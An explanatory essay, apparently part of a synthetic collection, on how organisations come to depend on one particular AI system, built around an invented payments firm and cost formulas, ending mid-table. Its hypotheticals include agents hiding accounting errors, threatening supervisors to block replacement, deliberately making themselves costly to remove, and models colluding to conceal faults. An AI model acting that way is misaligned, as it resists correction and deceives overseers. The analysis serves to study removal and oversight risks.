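# Dependence on AI agents in general versus dependence on one particular AI system

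## What it means to depend on AI, and to depend on one AI system

An organisation depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when it needs AI to do much of its work. This dependence is general if any of several capable systems would do. It is particular if the organisation would lose much of its output without one specific system, even if every rival stayed on the market. The distinction matters for AI safety because people who suspect a system of pursuing the wrong aims must decide whether to remove it, and removal may take a weekend under general dependence but many months under particular dependence.

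Marram is an invented company that moves money from shoppers' cards to shops' bank accounts. Sixty engineers used to maintain its payments software. Now eight people supervise AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and software tools to carry out long tasks. The agents write and repair the code, follow up on failed transfers and balance the accounts every night. They all run on the same model, and for fourteen months they have kept notes on what they learned.

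### Two removal tests

In the general removal test, every maker's capable AI models stop working, but Marram keeps its files. Its eight people cannot do the work of sixty, so unexplained failures pile up within days and the company starts turning customers away. Marram fails, so it is generally dependent on AI.

In the particular removal test, only Marram's own system disappears, together with its notes, and every other system stays on sale. The outcome now depends on facts that didn't matter before. If the eight supervisors keep the bank procedures in their own manuals and give a second model a share of the live work every month, Marram loses a weekend but passes. If the only account of those procedures was in the agents' notes, and nobody has ever tried another model on the payments code, Marram fails this test too.

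So a company can fail the general test and pass the particular one. The reverse can also happen, though only in a more unusual company. Suppose Marram had kept its sixty engineers and used a single agent to log every transfer sent and every exception each bank makes. If that agent and its log disappeared, payments would stop, because nobody could tell which shops had been paid, and rival models would have no record either. If every AI model stopped working but the log survived, the engineers could use it to continue the payments by hand. This version of Marram would fail the particular test and pass the general one. That result depends on the general test leaving the records intact. If the test removed them too, any company that failed the particular test would also fail the general one, because losing everything is at least as harmful as losing one part of it.

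The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, drew a similar line in its October 2025 report on AI, treating criticality and substitutability as separate things to monitor. An AI service is critical if its failure could significantly impair a financial institution's viability or its most important operations. Substitutability is how readily the institution could replace the service, and the FSB's proposed indicators include estimates of switching costs and switching time. The removal tests keep the two fully separate, whereas the FSB says a service may be less critical if it is easy to replace.

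Much of the writing on AI risk is only about dependence on AI in general. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI infrastructure with power grids, which a society cannot shut off without immense harm. It describes this dependence as self-reinforcing, because once AI-managed operations set the pace, keeping up takes still more AI. This can happen even if every individual AI system is replaceable, just as a grid operator may be able to replace every generator and still be unable to do without electricity. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a harm of this general kind, which could occur without AI systems deliberately scheming or trying to seize power.

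### Provider, model, instance and accumulated state

The words "Marram's own system" could refer to four things. The provider is the company that sells access. The model is a set of weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Many customers may run the same model at once. An instance is one running copy, with its own task, permissions and context. Accumulated agent state is the notes, learned procedures, configuration and half-finished work that an agent builds up in use and stores outside the weights.

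Research on identifying AI agents draws similar distinctions, though the terms vary. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed a label with one part shared by all instances of a system and another unique to each instance. The shared part changes whenever the underlying model changes. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the agent (a configured deployment with its instructions and tools) and the workload (a running process). One configuration may run as thousands of workloads at the same time. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), by contrast, counts state, memory and interaction history as part of the instance. That definition is useful for tracing an action to its source but poorly suited to a removal decision, because Marram can lose either a running copy or the notes while keeping the other, and the two losses have very different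 consequences.

Say Marram runs forty instances on a normal night. An engineer who stops one of them loses almost nothing if the record of its work is stored elsewhere, because a fresh instance of the same model can read the record and take over. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* shows why the record's location matters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first put each agent's session log in the same container as its working environment and its harness, the software that calls the model and passes on its tool requests. When a container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then moved the log outside the container so that a new harness could fetch it and resume from the last recorded event. They describe the difference with an old comparison between servers treated as pets, which their owners can't do without, and servers treated as interchangeable cattle.

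Deleting the notes, however, would force Marram to spend months relearning what it used to know. Over fourteen months its agents recorded which bank rejects an accented letter in a payee's name, which partner sends its files late at the end of a quarter, and which repairs looked right but failed. Forty new instances of the same model would start without any of this knowledge. More computing power could not recover it quickly, since quarter-end problems appear only at the end of a quarter. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), which concerns individual people and their AI assistants, similarly argues that a user who leaves a provider loses "accumulated memory capital" along with the service if the histories are not portable.

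A customer can, however, change providers and keep the same model. Developers once had to use Microsoft's Azure cloud for most OpenAI services. In April 2026, a day after OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership, OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon's cloud would also offer the models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). By September, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was selling GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, through its Bedrock service, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Moving from OpenAI to AWS may fix a problem Marram has with support or billing, but it would not resolve a suspicion about the model, because the same weights would still run Marram's payments. According to OpenAI's documentation, Bedrock supported only some features of OpenAI's own programming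 interface in July 2026, so a customer that relied on the missing ones would have to rewrite code.

Marram could also keep its provider and switch models. AWS hosts Claude on the same infrastructure as the GPT models (InfoQ, 2026).

Which of these things counts as the agent itself is partly a matter of choice. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define the lasting agent as P = (I, M, B), where I is an identity record, M is memory including unfinished work, and B is a versioned body of code, prompts and tools. The model, the harness and the host machine belong to a separate set, E = (R, H, D), which the owner may replace. On this definition, a company that swaps the model keeps its agent. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, ask what a language model refers to when it produces the word "I", and consider several possible answers.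 Deleting a saved copy of the weights destroys the system if the system is its weights, only reduces it if the system is a whole family of related models, and takes nothing from it if the system is a goal that something else still pursues. The choice has practical consequences for Marram, because removal helps only if it reaches the faulty part.

### Misalignment and the acceptable substitute

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. A Marram agent that misreads a currency code has made an error, but it is misaligned if it marks unbalanced accounts as balanced because training rewarded clean reports, and hides the evidence from its supervisors. The FSB uses "misaligned" more loosely, for any system whose objectives, outputs or decisions deviate from intended standards, and lists false statements by language models among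 the contributing causes.

The fault may lie in the weights, so that every instance of the model shares it and a restart won't fix it. It may also lie in the accumulated state. For example, an instruction in the notes to skip a check will still affect later instances after Marram changes the model, if Marram carries the notes across. An acceptable substitute must therefore be free of the fault that prompted the removal, as well as able to do the work and ready in time.

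### Active and passive leverage

Leverage is what a system can extract, or get away with, because its users would lose a lot by removing it. Leverage is active when the system threatens to withhold work or do damage. Suppose Marram's supervisors schedule an agent's replacement, and the agent, which reads the company's email, finds the plan and replies that the month-end run will fail if they go ahead. For the threat to work, the agent must learn of the plan, have a way to carry out the threat, and get people to believe it.

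An AI system can have passive leverage without making a threat or having any information about its supervisors' discussions. Suppose the supervisors notice odd entries in the accounts in November. Replacing the system would take three months and the Christmas season is coming, so they agree to look at the matter again in January, and the odd entries continue in the meantime.

Political scientists have a similar pair of terms for the power of business over governments. Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, call such power automatic when policymakers anticipate what firms might do, such as cut investment, and adjust policy before anyone asks them to. It is intentional when a firm has to use it deliberately, for instance in a negotiation. In the 2008 bank rescues they study, one large British bank could defeat the government's preferred plan because it earned most of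 its revenue abroad, while large American banks could not defy their regulators because their future income depended on the US market. The parallel with AI is close for automatic power but looser for intentional power, because the British bank could rely on its foreign revenue. A payments agent that Marram switches off has no comparable alternative, and its threats would have to rest on the harm it could do to Marram.

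A system could also act to increase its passive leverage. Without threatening anyone, an agent might make itself more expensive to remove by writing its notes in a shorthand that other models read badly, or by leaving undocumented links throughout the payments code. Its supervisors would see only that migration kept getting more expensive, and they would have trouble telling this behavior from ordinary untidiness, which has the same effect.

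The supervisors can switch the system off throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. They also point out that delegation alone is not a permanent loss of control, since people may keep their decision rights and their options for replacement. Passive leverage leaves Marram's decision rights intact but makes the company less willing to use them. Its willingness depends on how the likely harm from waiting compares with the switching cost, meaning the engineering time, retesting, lost state and temporarily weaker output that a move would involve.

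### The vendor's leverage and the system's leverage

The company that sells an AI system has its own leverage. It can raise the price, change the terms or retire a model, and a customer that cannot leave has to accept this. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes one form of this as "software production lock-in". An organisation adapts its development knowledge, agent workflows, tests and knowledge bases to one model or platform, and each adaptation makes switching harder and less attractive. The same adaptations would deter Marram from removing a model it distrusts. But the vendor will not necessarily defend the model, and may want it gone as much as the customer does if it finds a dangerous fault.

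Each kind of leverage can exist without the other. If Marram downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the maker has published, and runs it on its own machines, no vendor can switch it off. The FSB observes that such models can reduce dependence on specific providers. But Marram's notes, tests and habits may still fit that model so closely that nobody wants to replace it, which gives the model passive leverage even though no vendor has any. Conversely, a vendor may hold Marram to a long contract but let it choose freely among five models, none of them hard to remove.

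Most of the evidence on switching concerns vendors. Even the Pentagon's removal of Claude grew out of a dispute with Anthropic, not a suspicion about the model's aims. This evidence is still relevant to a misaligned system, since engineers must rebuild and retest whatever the reason for the move. But replacing a misaligned system may be harder. A customer that leaves over a fault must check whether the rival has it too, and so can't accept just any rival that does the work, as it could if it were leaving over price. In an ordinary change of supplier, the outgoing agents can write the handover notes, but Marram could hardly rely on notes from a system it was removing for deceit. On the other hand, a vendor that shares the suspicion may help with the move, which a vendor in a contract dispute has little reason to do.

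Two questions follow. Does a misaligned system get leverage from a company's need for some capable AI, or only from its need for that particular system? And when does general dependence turn into particular dependence, so that a company that bought a replaceable service finds months later that it can no longer replace it?

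## Which kind of dependence gives leverage: theory and arguments

Sociologists worked on the first of these questions long before anyone could buy an AI agent. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. Someone may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so he treated power as a property of the relation between two parties. His central claim fits on one line:

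Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

In Emerson's theory, B's dependence on A grows with B's investment in the goals that A helps B reach, and shrinks as those goals become available to B elsewhere. Emerson treated an alternative as less available if it was harder to reach, so a substitute that takes a year to install is only partly available. He left how the two factors combine as an empirical question.

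For Marram, the first factor is its stake in getting the payments work done, and the second is how easily it could get that work from another source. The first corresponds to general dependence and the second to particular dependence, but only roughly, because Marram's other sources include people. If it could rehire its engineers in a week, it would have just as much at stake in its payments but would no longer be generally dependent on AI. In Emerson's terms, Marram is dependent on AI in general if it has a large stake and no good human alternative. It is dependent on one particular system if it also has no other good alternative, such as a different AI system.

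Emerson illustrated the second factor with children. Two children, A and B, have only each other to play with, and they take turns. Then a third child moves in nearby and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate their games, even if none of the children understood why. Similarly, the first model at Marram has less leverage once a second model can do the payments work, although the first model itself has not changed.

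Emerson asked whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its center fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he thought scarcity played the decisive part. Similarly, an AI system that handles every payment is important to Marram, but its leverage depends on how hard it would be to find another.

Emerson's definition of power fits active leverage better than passive leverage. He defined power as the amount of resistance that A could overcome in B, and said it becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather refuse. Marram's supervisors put off an investigation until after Christmas because of their own estimate of the switching cost, and nobody had demanded anything. Emerson's account of dependence still explains why they waited, but a researcher who looked only for changes in conduct that followed a demand would miss the case.

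While they wait, Marram's supervisors may also undergo what Emerson called "cost reduction," a change in the weaker party's values that makes giving way less painful. They might come to regard the odd entries as normal and widen the margin of error they allow in the nightly accounts. They would then feel less pressure but remain just as dependent on the system and just as exposed to whatever it did next.

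In Emerson's scheme, the weaker party can change the relation itself in four ways. It can want less of what the stronger party supplies, find other suppliers, give the stronger party more reason to value the relation, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives, usually by joining forces with others in the same position. Marram could do the first by retraining engineers and the second by keeping another model in use. The third would require a system that wants something only Marram can grant. Marram could use the fourth by joining other customers against a vendor, but AI systems could also use it against Marram.

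### Power inside an organisation

An AI agent works inside a company, so it resembles a department more than an outside supplier. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) proposed that a department's power within an organization depends on how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it is to replace, and how central it is to other departments' work. Together, these give the department control over things that other departments need.

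At Marram, the agent that balances the accounts every night is central, because transfers stop the next morning if it fails. The agent that drafts the monthly newsletter for shops is less central, because nobody would notice for weeks if it stopped. The balancing agent also copes with uncertainty, since it can predict which bank will reject a file and why. But if a second model could read the same notes and take over by midnight, the balancing agent would have little power under the theory, even though it is central.

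The evidence for this theory is respectable but mixed, and all of it comes from human organisations. Hickson's 1989 retrospective, *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, traced the idea to the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had suggested that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. Hickson's team tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which they chose because every site had the same easily understood departments, and he recalled clear results. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version. Nienhüser reviewed research on resource dependence theory, a related account of how organisations respond to those who control what they need, and judged the theory empirically well confirmed.

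Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, disputed this mechanism, arguing that a department's power comes from its place in the organisation's workflow rather than the balance of dependence between any two departments. If they are right, Marram should ask what else stops when an agent stops, as well as how much its direct users need it. Replacement still matters because a central agent's absence causes more loss per day, and a ready substitute shortens that absence.

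Human departments bargain for budgets and resent being passed over, and studies of their power partly reflect these motives. AI agents may not share them. The findings are therefore more likely to hold for passive leverage, which requires only that removing the agent would leave a harmful gap in the work, than for threats.

### The price of removing one system

A company can put a rough price on its dependence. Let v be the weekly value of Marram's work with its present system, u the weekly value during a switch, and r the weekly value once engineers have fitted a replacement. The switch takes T weeks, Marram looks H weeks ahead, and the engineering costs E. Removing the present system then costs

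T(v − u) + (H − T)(v − r) + E

The first term is what Marram loses during the switch, and the second is what it loses afterwards if the replacement is not quite as good. If Marram removed every AI system instead, it would lose H(v − z), where z is the weekly value of its work without AI.

Suppose Marram's work is worth 2.0 million dollars a week with its present system, 1.9 million with a fitted replacement and 0.4 million without AI. Switching takes ten weeks and costs 1 million dollars in engineering, and Marram looks a year ahead. The price depends heavily on what Marram does during those ten weeks.

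| What Marram removes (costs in millions of dollars) | Loss during switch | Loss afterwards | Engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its present system, with no AI during the switch (u = 0.4) | 16.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 21.2 |
| Its present system, with a second model as a fallback (u = 1.8) | 2.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| All AI for the whole year | – | – | – | 83.2 |

Without a fallback, Marram has no AI during the switch, so each week costs it v − z, or 1.6 million, which is also the weekly measure of its general dependence. If Marram had kept enough engineers to earn 1.6 million a week without AI, the same ten-week switch would have cost 9.2 million instead of 21.2 million. General dependence raises the weekly cost of a switch but doesn't make it take longer.

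Lacking a fallback also makes delays more expensive. Each extra week of switching is one week less with the fitted replacement, so it costs r − u, which is 1.5 million without a fallback and 0.1 million with one. If the bank procedures were harder to transfer than expected and the switch took thirty weeks, the total would rise from 21.2 million to 51.2 million without a fallback, and from 7.2 million to 9.2 million with one. Marram's supervisors can't know in advance how long a switch will take, and a bad estimate is a much greater risk for a company without a fallback.

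Suppose a rival model could replace the present system tonight, doing the work equally well and requiring no engineering. Removing the present system would cost nothing, although removing all AI would still cost 83.2 million. So general dependence alone gives a misaligned system no leverage. It has leverage only if there is also some dependence on that particular system, and general dependence then multiplies the effect.

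Marram can always remove its system without replacing it, which also limits how much the system could extract. If its staff could earn 1.9 million a week by hand, a year without AI would cost 5.2 million, which is less than even the switch with a fallback. The system could then extract at most 5.2 million. As the case of the lost transfer log showed, this limit holds only if the company's records survive.

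The fallback saves 14 million if Marram has to remove its system. If the chance of that is one in ten each year, the saving averages 1.4 million a year, which Marram can compare with the price of keeping a second model in regular use. But the figure of 1.8 million assumes that the second model is an acceptable substitute. If it has the same fault, Marram can't use it, and u drops back to 0.4 million.

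### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the price of removal, but a decision also needs the cost of keeping a misaligned system and the damage that such a system might do on the way out. Let C be the price of removal, p the probability that the system is misaligned, D the harm that a misaligned system would do to Marram over the year if it stayed, and X the harm it would do while Marram was removing it. On average, removal is the cheaper course when

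p(D − X) > C

If D is 40 million, and we assume for now that the system would do no damage on its way out, Marram should remove it without a fallback only if the probability of misalignment is above 53%. With a fallback, the threshold falls to 18%. Two companies could therefore look at the same suspicious entries and agree that the chance of misalignment is 30%, yet the one with a fallback would remove the system and the one without would keep it. The second company need not be careless to do so, because removal would cost it more.

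A parting loss of 10 million, perhaps from corrupted records, raises those thresholds to 71% and 24%. Active leverage works through this loss, X, because a threat is an attempt to make the supervisors expect a larger one. If they come to believe that X is as large as D, removal never looks worthwhile, however strong the evidence of misalignment. Passive leverage works through C, the ordinary cost of switching, and does not depend on what the supervisors believe about X.

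These thresholds include only Marram's own losses. If a misaligned agent quietly underpaid thousands of small shops, most of the harm would fall outside the company, and Marram would keep the system at levels of suspicion that the shops would find intolerable. The arithmetic can show how the cost of removing the system affects how much suspicion is needed to act, but the supervisors may still get p wrong, especially if the system hides the evidence.

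Removing all AI would cost Marram 83.2 million, more than the full 40 million of expected harm, so removal would not be worthwhile even if misalignment were proven. General dependence could therefore protect a misaligned system if removing it meant removing every other AI system too.

### Harm from general dependence alone

General dependence can also do harm without giving any misaligned system leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. Workers have received about 60% of US gross domestic product for over a century, and household spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. Governments have needed taxpayers, and even dictators have needed soldiers, who may refuse orders. If AI does the work and staffs the security forces, and most tax comes from the profits of AI's owners, governments can be less responsive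 to their citizens. Kulveit and his co-authors compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on the people they govern.

Emerson's equation fits this argument well, with people as the supplier. Citizens' power over a state equals the state's dependence on them, so it falls when the state finds another source of labour and revenue. Similarly, a child loses power over a playmate whose attention shifts to a newcomer.

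Replacing a model would not help, because the drift could continue even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. The usual political remedies may not solve the problem either. If the state taxed AI profits and paid citizens an income, it would protect them from poverty, but they would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and his co-authors describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the government.

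The argument makes a strong case that general dependence can weaken people, but a weaker case that a misaligned AI system gains the power they lose. In the example of the rentier state, that power goes to officials and to whoever owns the source of income. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects a good deal of power to pass to AI systems in effect, because they would work too fast and at too large a scale for people to oversee. But whether a particular system could exploit that position still depends on how easily someone could replace it.

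*Superintelligence Strategy* says that effective control could end up with AIs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe what they call irreversible entanglement, in which people lose the skills they would need to take over again and shutting the AIs off would do more and more damage. An army that gave up AI would be outmatched by one that kept it, so governments would feel forced to rely on automated defence, and each step toward this reliance would look sensible by itself.

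In the cost formula, lost skills reduce z, the value of work without AI. If Marram's z fell from 0.4 million to 0.1 million a week, removing all AI would cost 98.8 million, up from 83.2 million. Removing one system without a fallback would cost 24.2 million, up from 21.2 million. Removing one system with a fallback would still cost 7.2 million.

Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that the formula is too optimistic when applied to a whole economy. If thousands of companies found a fault in the same model on the same day, they would all need the same few alternatives, whose makers might not have enough computing capacity to serve them all. Marram's fallback might exist but be unavailable. People who had lost their skills would also find it harder to tell whether a substitute was free of the fault. These are good reasons to doubt that a list of rival products guarantees a replacement. In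 both cases, though, general dependence would create leverage by making substitutes scarce or hard to judge, which is how particular dependence works.

### The objection that people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that such gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. He mainly criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a 2025 scenario by Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says that both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, pay too little attention to political conflict, and assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere.

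Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that the workers AI displaces now are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. The European Union, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so he thinks AI is more likely to spread at different speeds than to disempower everyone together. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI's development.

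If he is right, general dependence may stop short of the level in the gradual scenarios. A union contract that reserved some work for people would keep those people practiced at it. A country that adopted AI slowly would still have accountants and engineers who could work without it. In Marram's terms, resistance would keep z from falling.

Kulveit and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection. They consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and reply that pressures in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that did not, and a government could use AI to predict and suppress protest. Jedlička thinks they give conflict only marginal attention, but his own examples don't settle the matter in his favour. He accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often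 short-lived, that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order.

Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", workers and firms whose income depends on the continued growth of AI. They would oppose a shutdown to protect that income, even if no AI system had asked for their support. This would give AI passive political leverage, which would grow as general dependence grew.

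The two sides disagree largely about timing. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and he does not rule out that AI systems might try to take control. If people revolted in the second year of heavy AI use, plenty of them would still know how to do the work. After thirty years there might be few left who did, which is what Hendrycks and his co-authors fear. The critique gives good grounds to reject the claim that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would come early enough.

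### Diverse systems and coalitions

The engineer Eric Drexler offers a different reason for optimism. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people can use very capable AI systems without trusting any of them, provided the systems are diverse and have competing roles. Some would propose plans and others would criticise them. People would choose among the plans with advice from competing systems, specialised agents would carry out the steps, and separate systems would monitor the results. The central part of the argument, which comes from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, addresses the worry that question-answering systems would secretly cooperate to deceive people.

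According to Drexler, secret cooperation is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely and repeatedly face the same kind of decision. It is harder among many systems with different histories, opposed objectives, narrow channels of communication and little knowledge of one another's circumstances, especially if a single defector can ruin the plan. Drexler adds that designers already have ordinary reasons to prefer the second arrangement, because several different systems produce better proposals than one, independent critics catch more errors, and sparse connections prevent unwanted dependencies.

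Drexler writes about collusion, but the argument extends naturally to leverage. If Marram had four unrelated models that could each do the payments work, none of them could extract much by threatening to stop. Drexler's position thus agrees with the cost formula, in which a good fallback makes any one system easy to replace.

Emerson's fourth way of changing a relation shows how this protection could fail. Suppose one child, A, has two friends, B and C, who don't know each other. A is in the stronger position because A has two playmates and the others have one each. If B and C become friends, they gain an alternative, but A keeps both playmates. If they instead agree to play with A only as a pair, A has no alternative to the pair. Emerson called only this second case a coalition, and he saw the organisation of labour as a large historical example.

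The same distinction applies to Marram's models. Two models form a coalition if the second refuses to take over when the supervisors remove the first, or takes over and conceals what the first has done, but not if they only exchange messages about a failed transfer. With such a coalition, Marram would have nominally competing products but no real alternative. In theory, this would turn the company's general dependence into leverage, because removing the coalition's members could mean removing all usable AI. Later experiments test whether models protect one another.

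A coalition that withholds work has to be nearly complete. If three of Marram's four models refused to work, the fourth could still do the payments, as long as it had the capacity. A coalition that conceals a fault may succeed even if one member defects. Suppose three models approve false accounts and the fourth reports the error. The supervisors may still side with the majority, especially if they no longer understand the accounts well enough to check for themselves. One critic can disrupt a deception, as Drexler argues, but only if someone can recognise that the critic is correct.

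Sceptics raise a more basic objection. If several systems are much more capable than the people in charge, and all of them would do better by cooperating, people should not be confident that the incentives they designed will prevent it. The systems might cooperate in a way that nobody had considered. Copies of one model might cooperate especially easily, and most large language models have learned from much of the same text. Limits on communication may also fail when the systems work over the internet.

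Drexler's case partly survives this objection. He claims that people can build arrangements in which collusion would fail, and a badly designed arrangement doesn't refute that. People who use several copies of a model can treat them as one source of information and have a different model, with access to different records, do the checking. But companies may not choose a safe arrangement even if one is possible. Marram runs forty instances of a single model, which share fourteen months of notes and repeat similar work every night. It chose this setup because it was convenient, and the setup meets almost all the conditions that Drexler lists as favourable to collusion.

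A coalition may not be necessary. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures can become correlated when important institutions share the same models, infrastructure or decision processes. Two rival models might both approve a false entry because their makers trained them in similar ways, even if neither had any information about the other. Jedlička suggests that early choices about training may also leave traces in later versions of a model, so an upgrade from the same maker may have the same fault. For Marram's supervisors, a fault that every rival shares has much the same effect as a conspiracy, because none of the available models is an acceptable substitute.

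In either case, Marram would face a higher cost than the 7.2 million of a prepared switch. Doing without AI for the whole year would cost it 83.2 million. Marram could avoid most of the increase if it had access to one model that did not share the fault or belong to the coalition and had enough capacity to take over the payments.

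## How general dependence turns into dependence on one system

When Marram first looked for AI agents, several makers could have supplied them, and each had to match the others' terms. Fourteen months later those makers still sell good models, but none can offer what Marram already has. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He observed that a buyer may have many bidders before signing a contract and only one realistic supplier afterwards. The winner must keep matching its rivals' offers if the work needs nothing special, but the rivals can no longer compete on equal terms once either side has made lasting investments that are worth much less outside the relationship.

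Some of these investments are visible from the start, such as a machine built for one customer. Others grow while the two sides carry out the contract. Williamson explained this in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), using the example of what workers learn by doing the job. In the earlier book, he wrote that buyer and supplier also develop a specialised language that lets them communicate more efficiently.

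Almost all of Marram's investment is the kind that grows. On the first day the agents' notes were empty, and any rival could have started from the same point. Since then the agents have learned the habits of each bank, and the supervisors have learned which of the agents' warnings to take seriously and how to word a request so that nothing is left out. Nobody at Marram decided to make this investment and it never appeared on an invoice, so it is much easier to overlook than a custom machine.

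In Williamson's account, the supplier often ends up committed too, because its specialised equipment has little value elsewhere. The maker is less committed to Marram, because it can sell the same weights to thousands of other customers. If Marram leaves, the maker loses one customer, while Marram loses fourteen months of learning.

Williamson thought the contracting problems would vanish if nobody sought their own interest with guile, which he called opportunism. He assumed only that some people do this some of the time, and that it is hard to tell in advance who they are. Marram is in much the same position with AI models. An honest agent may cost as much to replace as a deceitful one, but Marram has to choose an agent before it knows which kind it is getting.

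### Hold-up and introductory prices

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), Klein, Crawford and Alchian worked out how much one side could take from the other after the investment. In their example, a publisher hires a printing press for $5,500 a day. The owner spends $1,500 a day running the press and $4,000 paying it off, and just breaks even. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can find an excuse to pay less, and the owner is better off accepting any offer above $3,500 than changing customers. The publisher can therefore take up to $2,000 a day from the owner, a practice economists call hold-up.

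The owner can also hold up the publisher for more money. If the publisher has no other press available at short notice, the owner can invent breakdowns or high maintenance costs, and the publisher will have trouble proving otherwise. Klein and his co-authors suggest this as one reason why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, since a newspaper has to come out that day but a book can wait for another printer. At Marram, the agent that balances the accounts every night is like the newspaper's press. The agent that drafts the monthly newsletter is more like the book printer, because Marram would have time to replace it.

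Buyers can foresee some of this, and sellers know it. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics of switching costs, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) found that sellers commonly compete for new customers with introductory offers and price wars, because customers who would lose a lot by leaving give their seller market power. They call this pattern of low prices followed by high ones "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In the simplest models, the early bargain makes up for the later high price, and customers do about as well as in an ordinary competitive market. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that real markets usually work less well than this, and that switching costs are on balance more likely to raise prices than lower them.

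The low starting price compensates Marram for a price rise that both sides expect, but it is much less likely to compensate for the risk that the model turns out to be misaligned and expensive to remove. Marram could ask for a discount to cover that risk, but neither side knows how large the risk is. The low price may even increase the risk, because it encourages Marram to hand over more work before testing a second model.

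Klein and his co-authors are most interested in ownership as a remedy. A publisher that owns its press can dismiss an operator who neglects it. But they add that the publisher is still exposed if this operator has a special ability to maintain the press, because it doesn't own the operator's skill. Similarly, Marram could own a copy of the weights and still depend on that one model.

### Repair knowledge in the tobacco factories

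The French sociologist Michel Crozier, whose idea about uncertainty inspired Hickson's theory, found workers with this kind of hold over their employer in France's state tobacco factories. Rules covered nearly everything there. Seniority, for example, decided which production worker got which post. But no rule could determine when a machine would break down, and only the maintenance workers could repair it. Each workshop had about a dozen of them, highly skilled and recruited through difficult practical tests.

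The maintenance workers took care to stay indispensable. They taught recruits by word of mouth and did not let machine operators attempt even small repairs. The drawings and repair instructions disappeared from the factories, so a supervisor who doubted their explanation for a stoppage had nothing to check it against. The operators had reason not to offend them, because their own work stopped when the machine did. The maintenance workers therefore had considerable power over people they did not formally manage.

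In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier argued that people in organisations are not driven by feeling alone but act as autonomous players, each with a personal strategy. On this view, the workers hid their methods because doing so benefited them, not because they lacked discipline.

Marram could end up in the supervisors' position without anyone deliberately removing the documentation, if nobody wrote any in the first place. However, the maintenance workers kept their knowledge in their heads, and the factory had no access to it. Marram can record every command its agents run and give the record to another model, which may be able to reconstruct much of the agents' knowledge.

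### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

An employee can also use the employer's money to become irreplaceable. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, give the examples of a secretary who designs a filing system nobody else can follow and a plant manager who is always in the middle of a project only he can complete. In their formal model, the head of a company chooses how much of the owners' money to invest in the kind of business he runs best.

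Let I be the amount invested. It earns a·B(I) under the present manager and b·B(I) under the best available successor, where B(I) rises with I, though by less and less. The model makes two main assumptions. The investment is specific to the manager, so a is greater than b. It is also irreversible, so a successor cannot sell the assets and recover the money. After the manager has spent it, the board compares what the company would earn under each of them, and the difference is

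a·B(I) − b·B(I) = (a − b)·B(I)

The manager bargains for a share of the difference between what the company is worth under him and what it would be worth under a successor. He may take that share as salary, perks or freedom to run the company as he likes. The cost of the investment does not affect this difference, because the money is gone whoever runs the company. The owners would want him to stop when another dollar of investment earns only a dollar, but he carries on because the difference is still growing at that point.

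Suppose a railway could spend 10 million dollars on an upgrade that would earn 9 million under the present manager but only 5 million under a successor. The owners should refuse, because the upgrade loses money even under the present manager. If he goes ahead anyway, his advantage over a successor grows by 4 million. Suppose he can bargain for half of that.

| Millions of dollars | No upgrade | Upgrade, manager stays | Upgrade, successor takes over |
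|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of upgrade | 0 | 10 | 10 |
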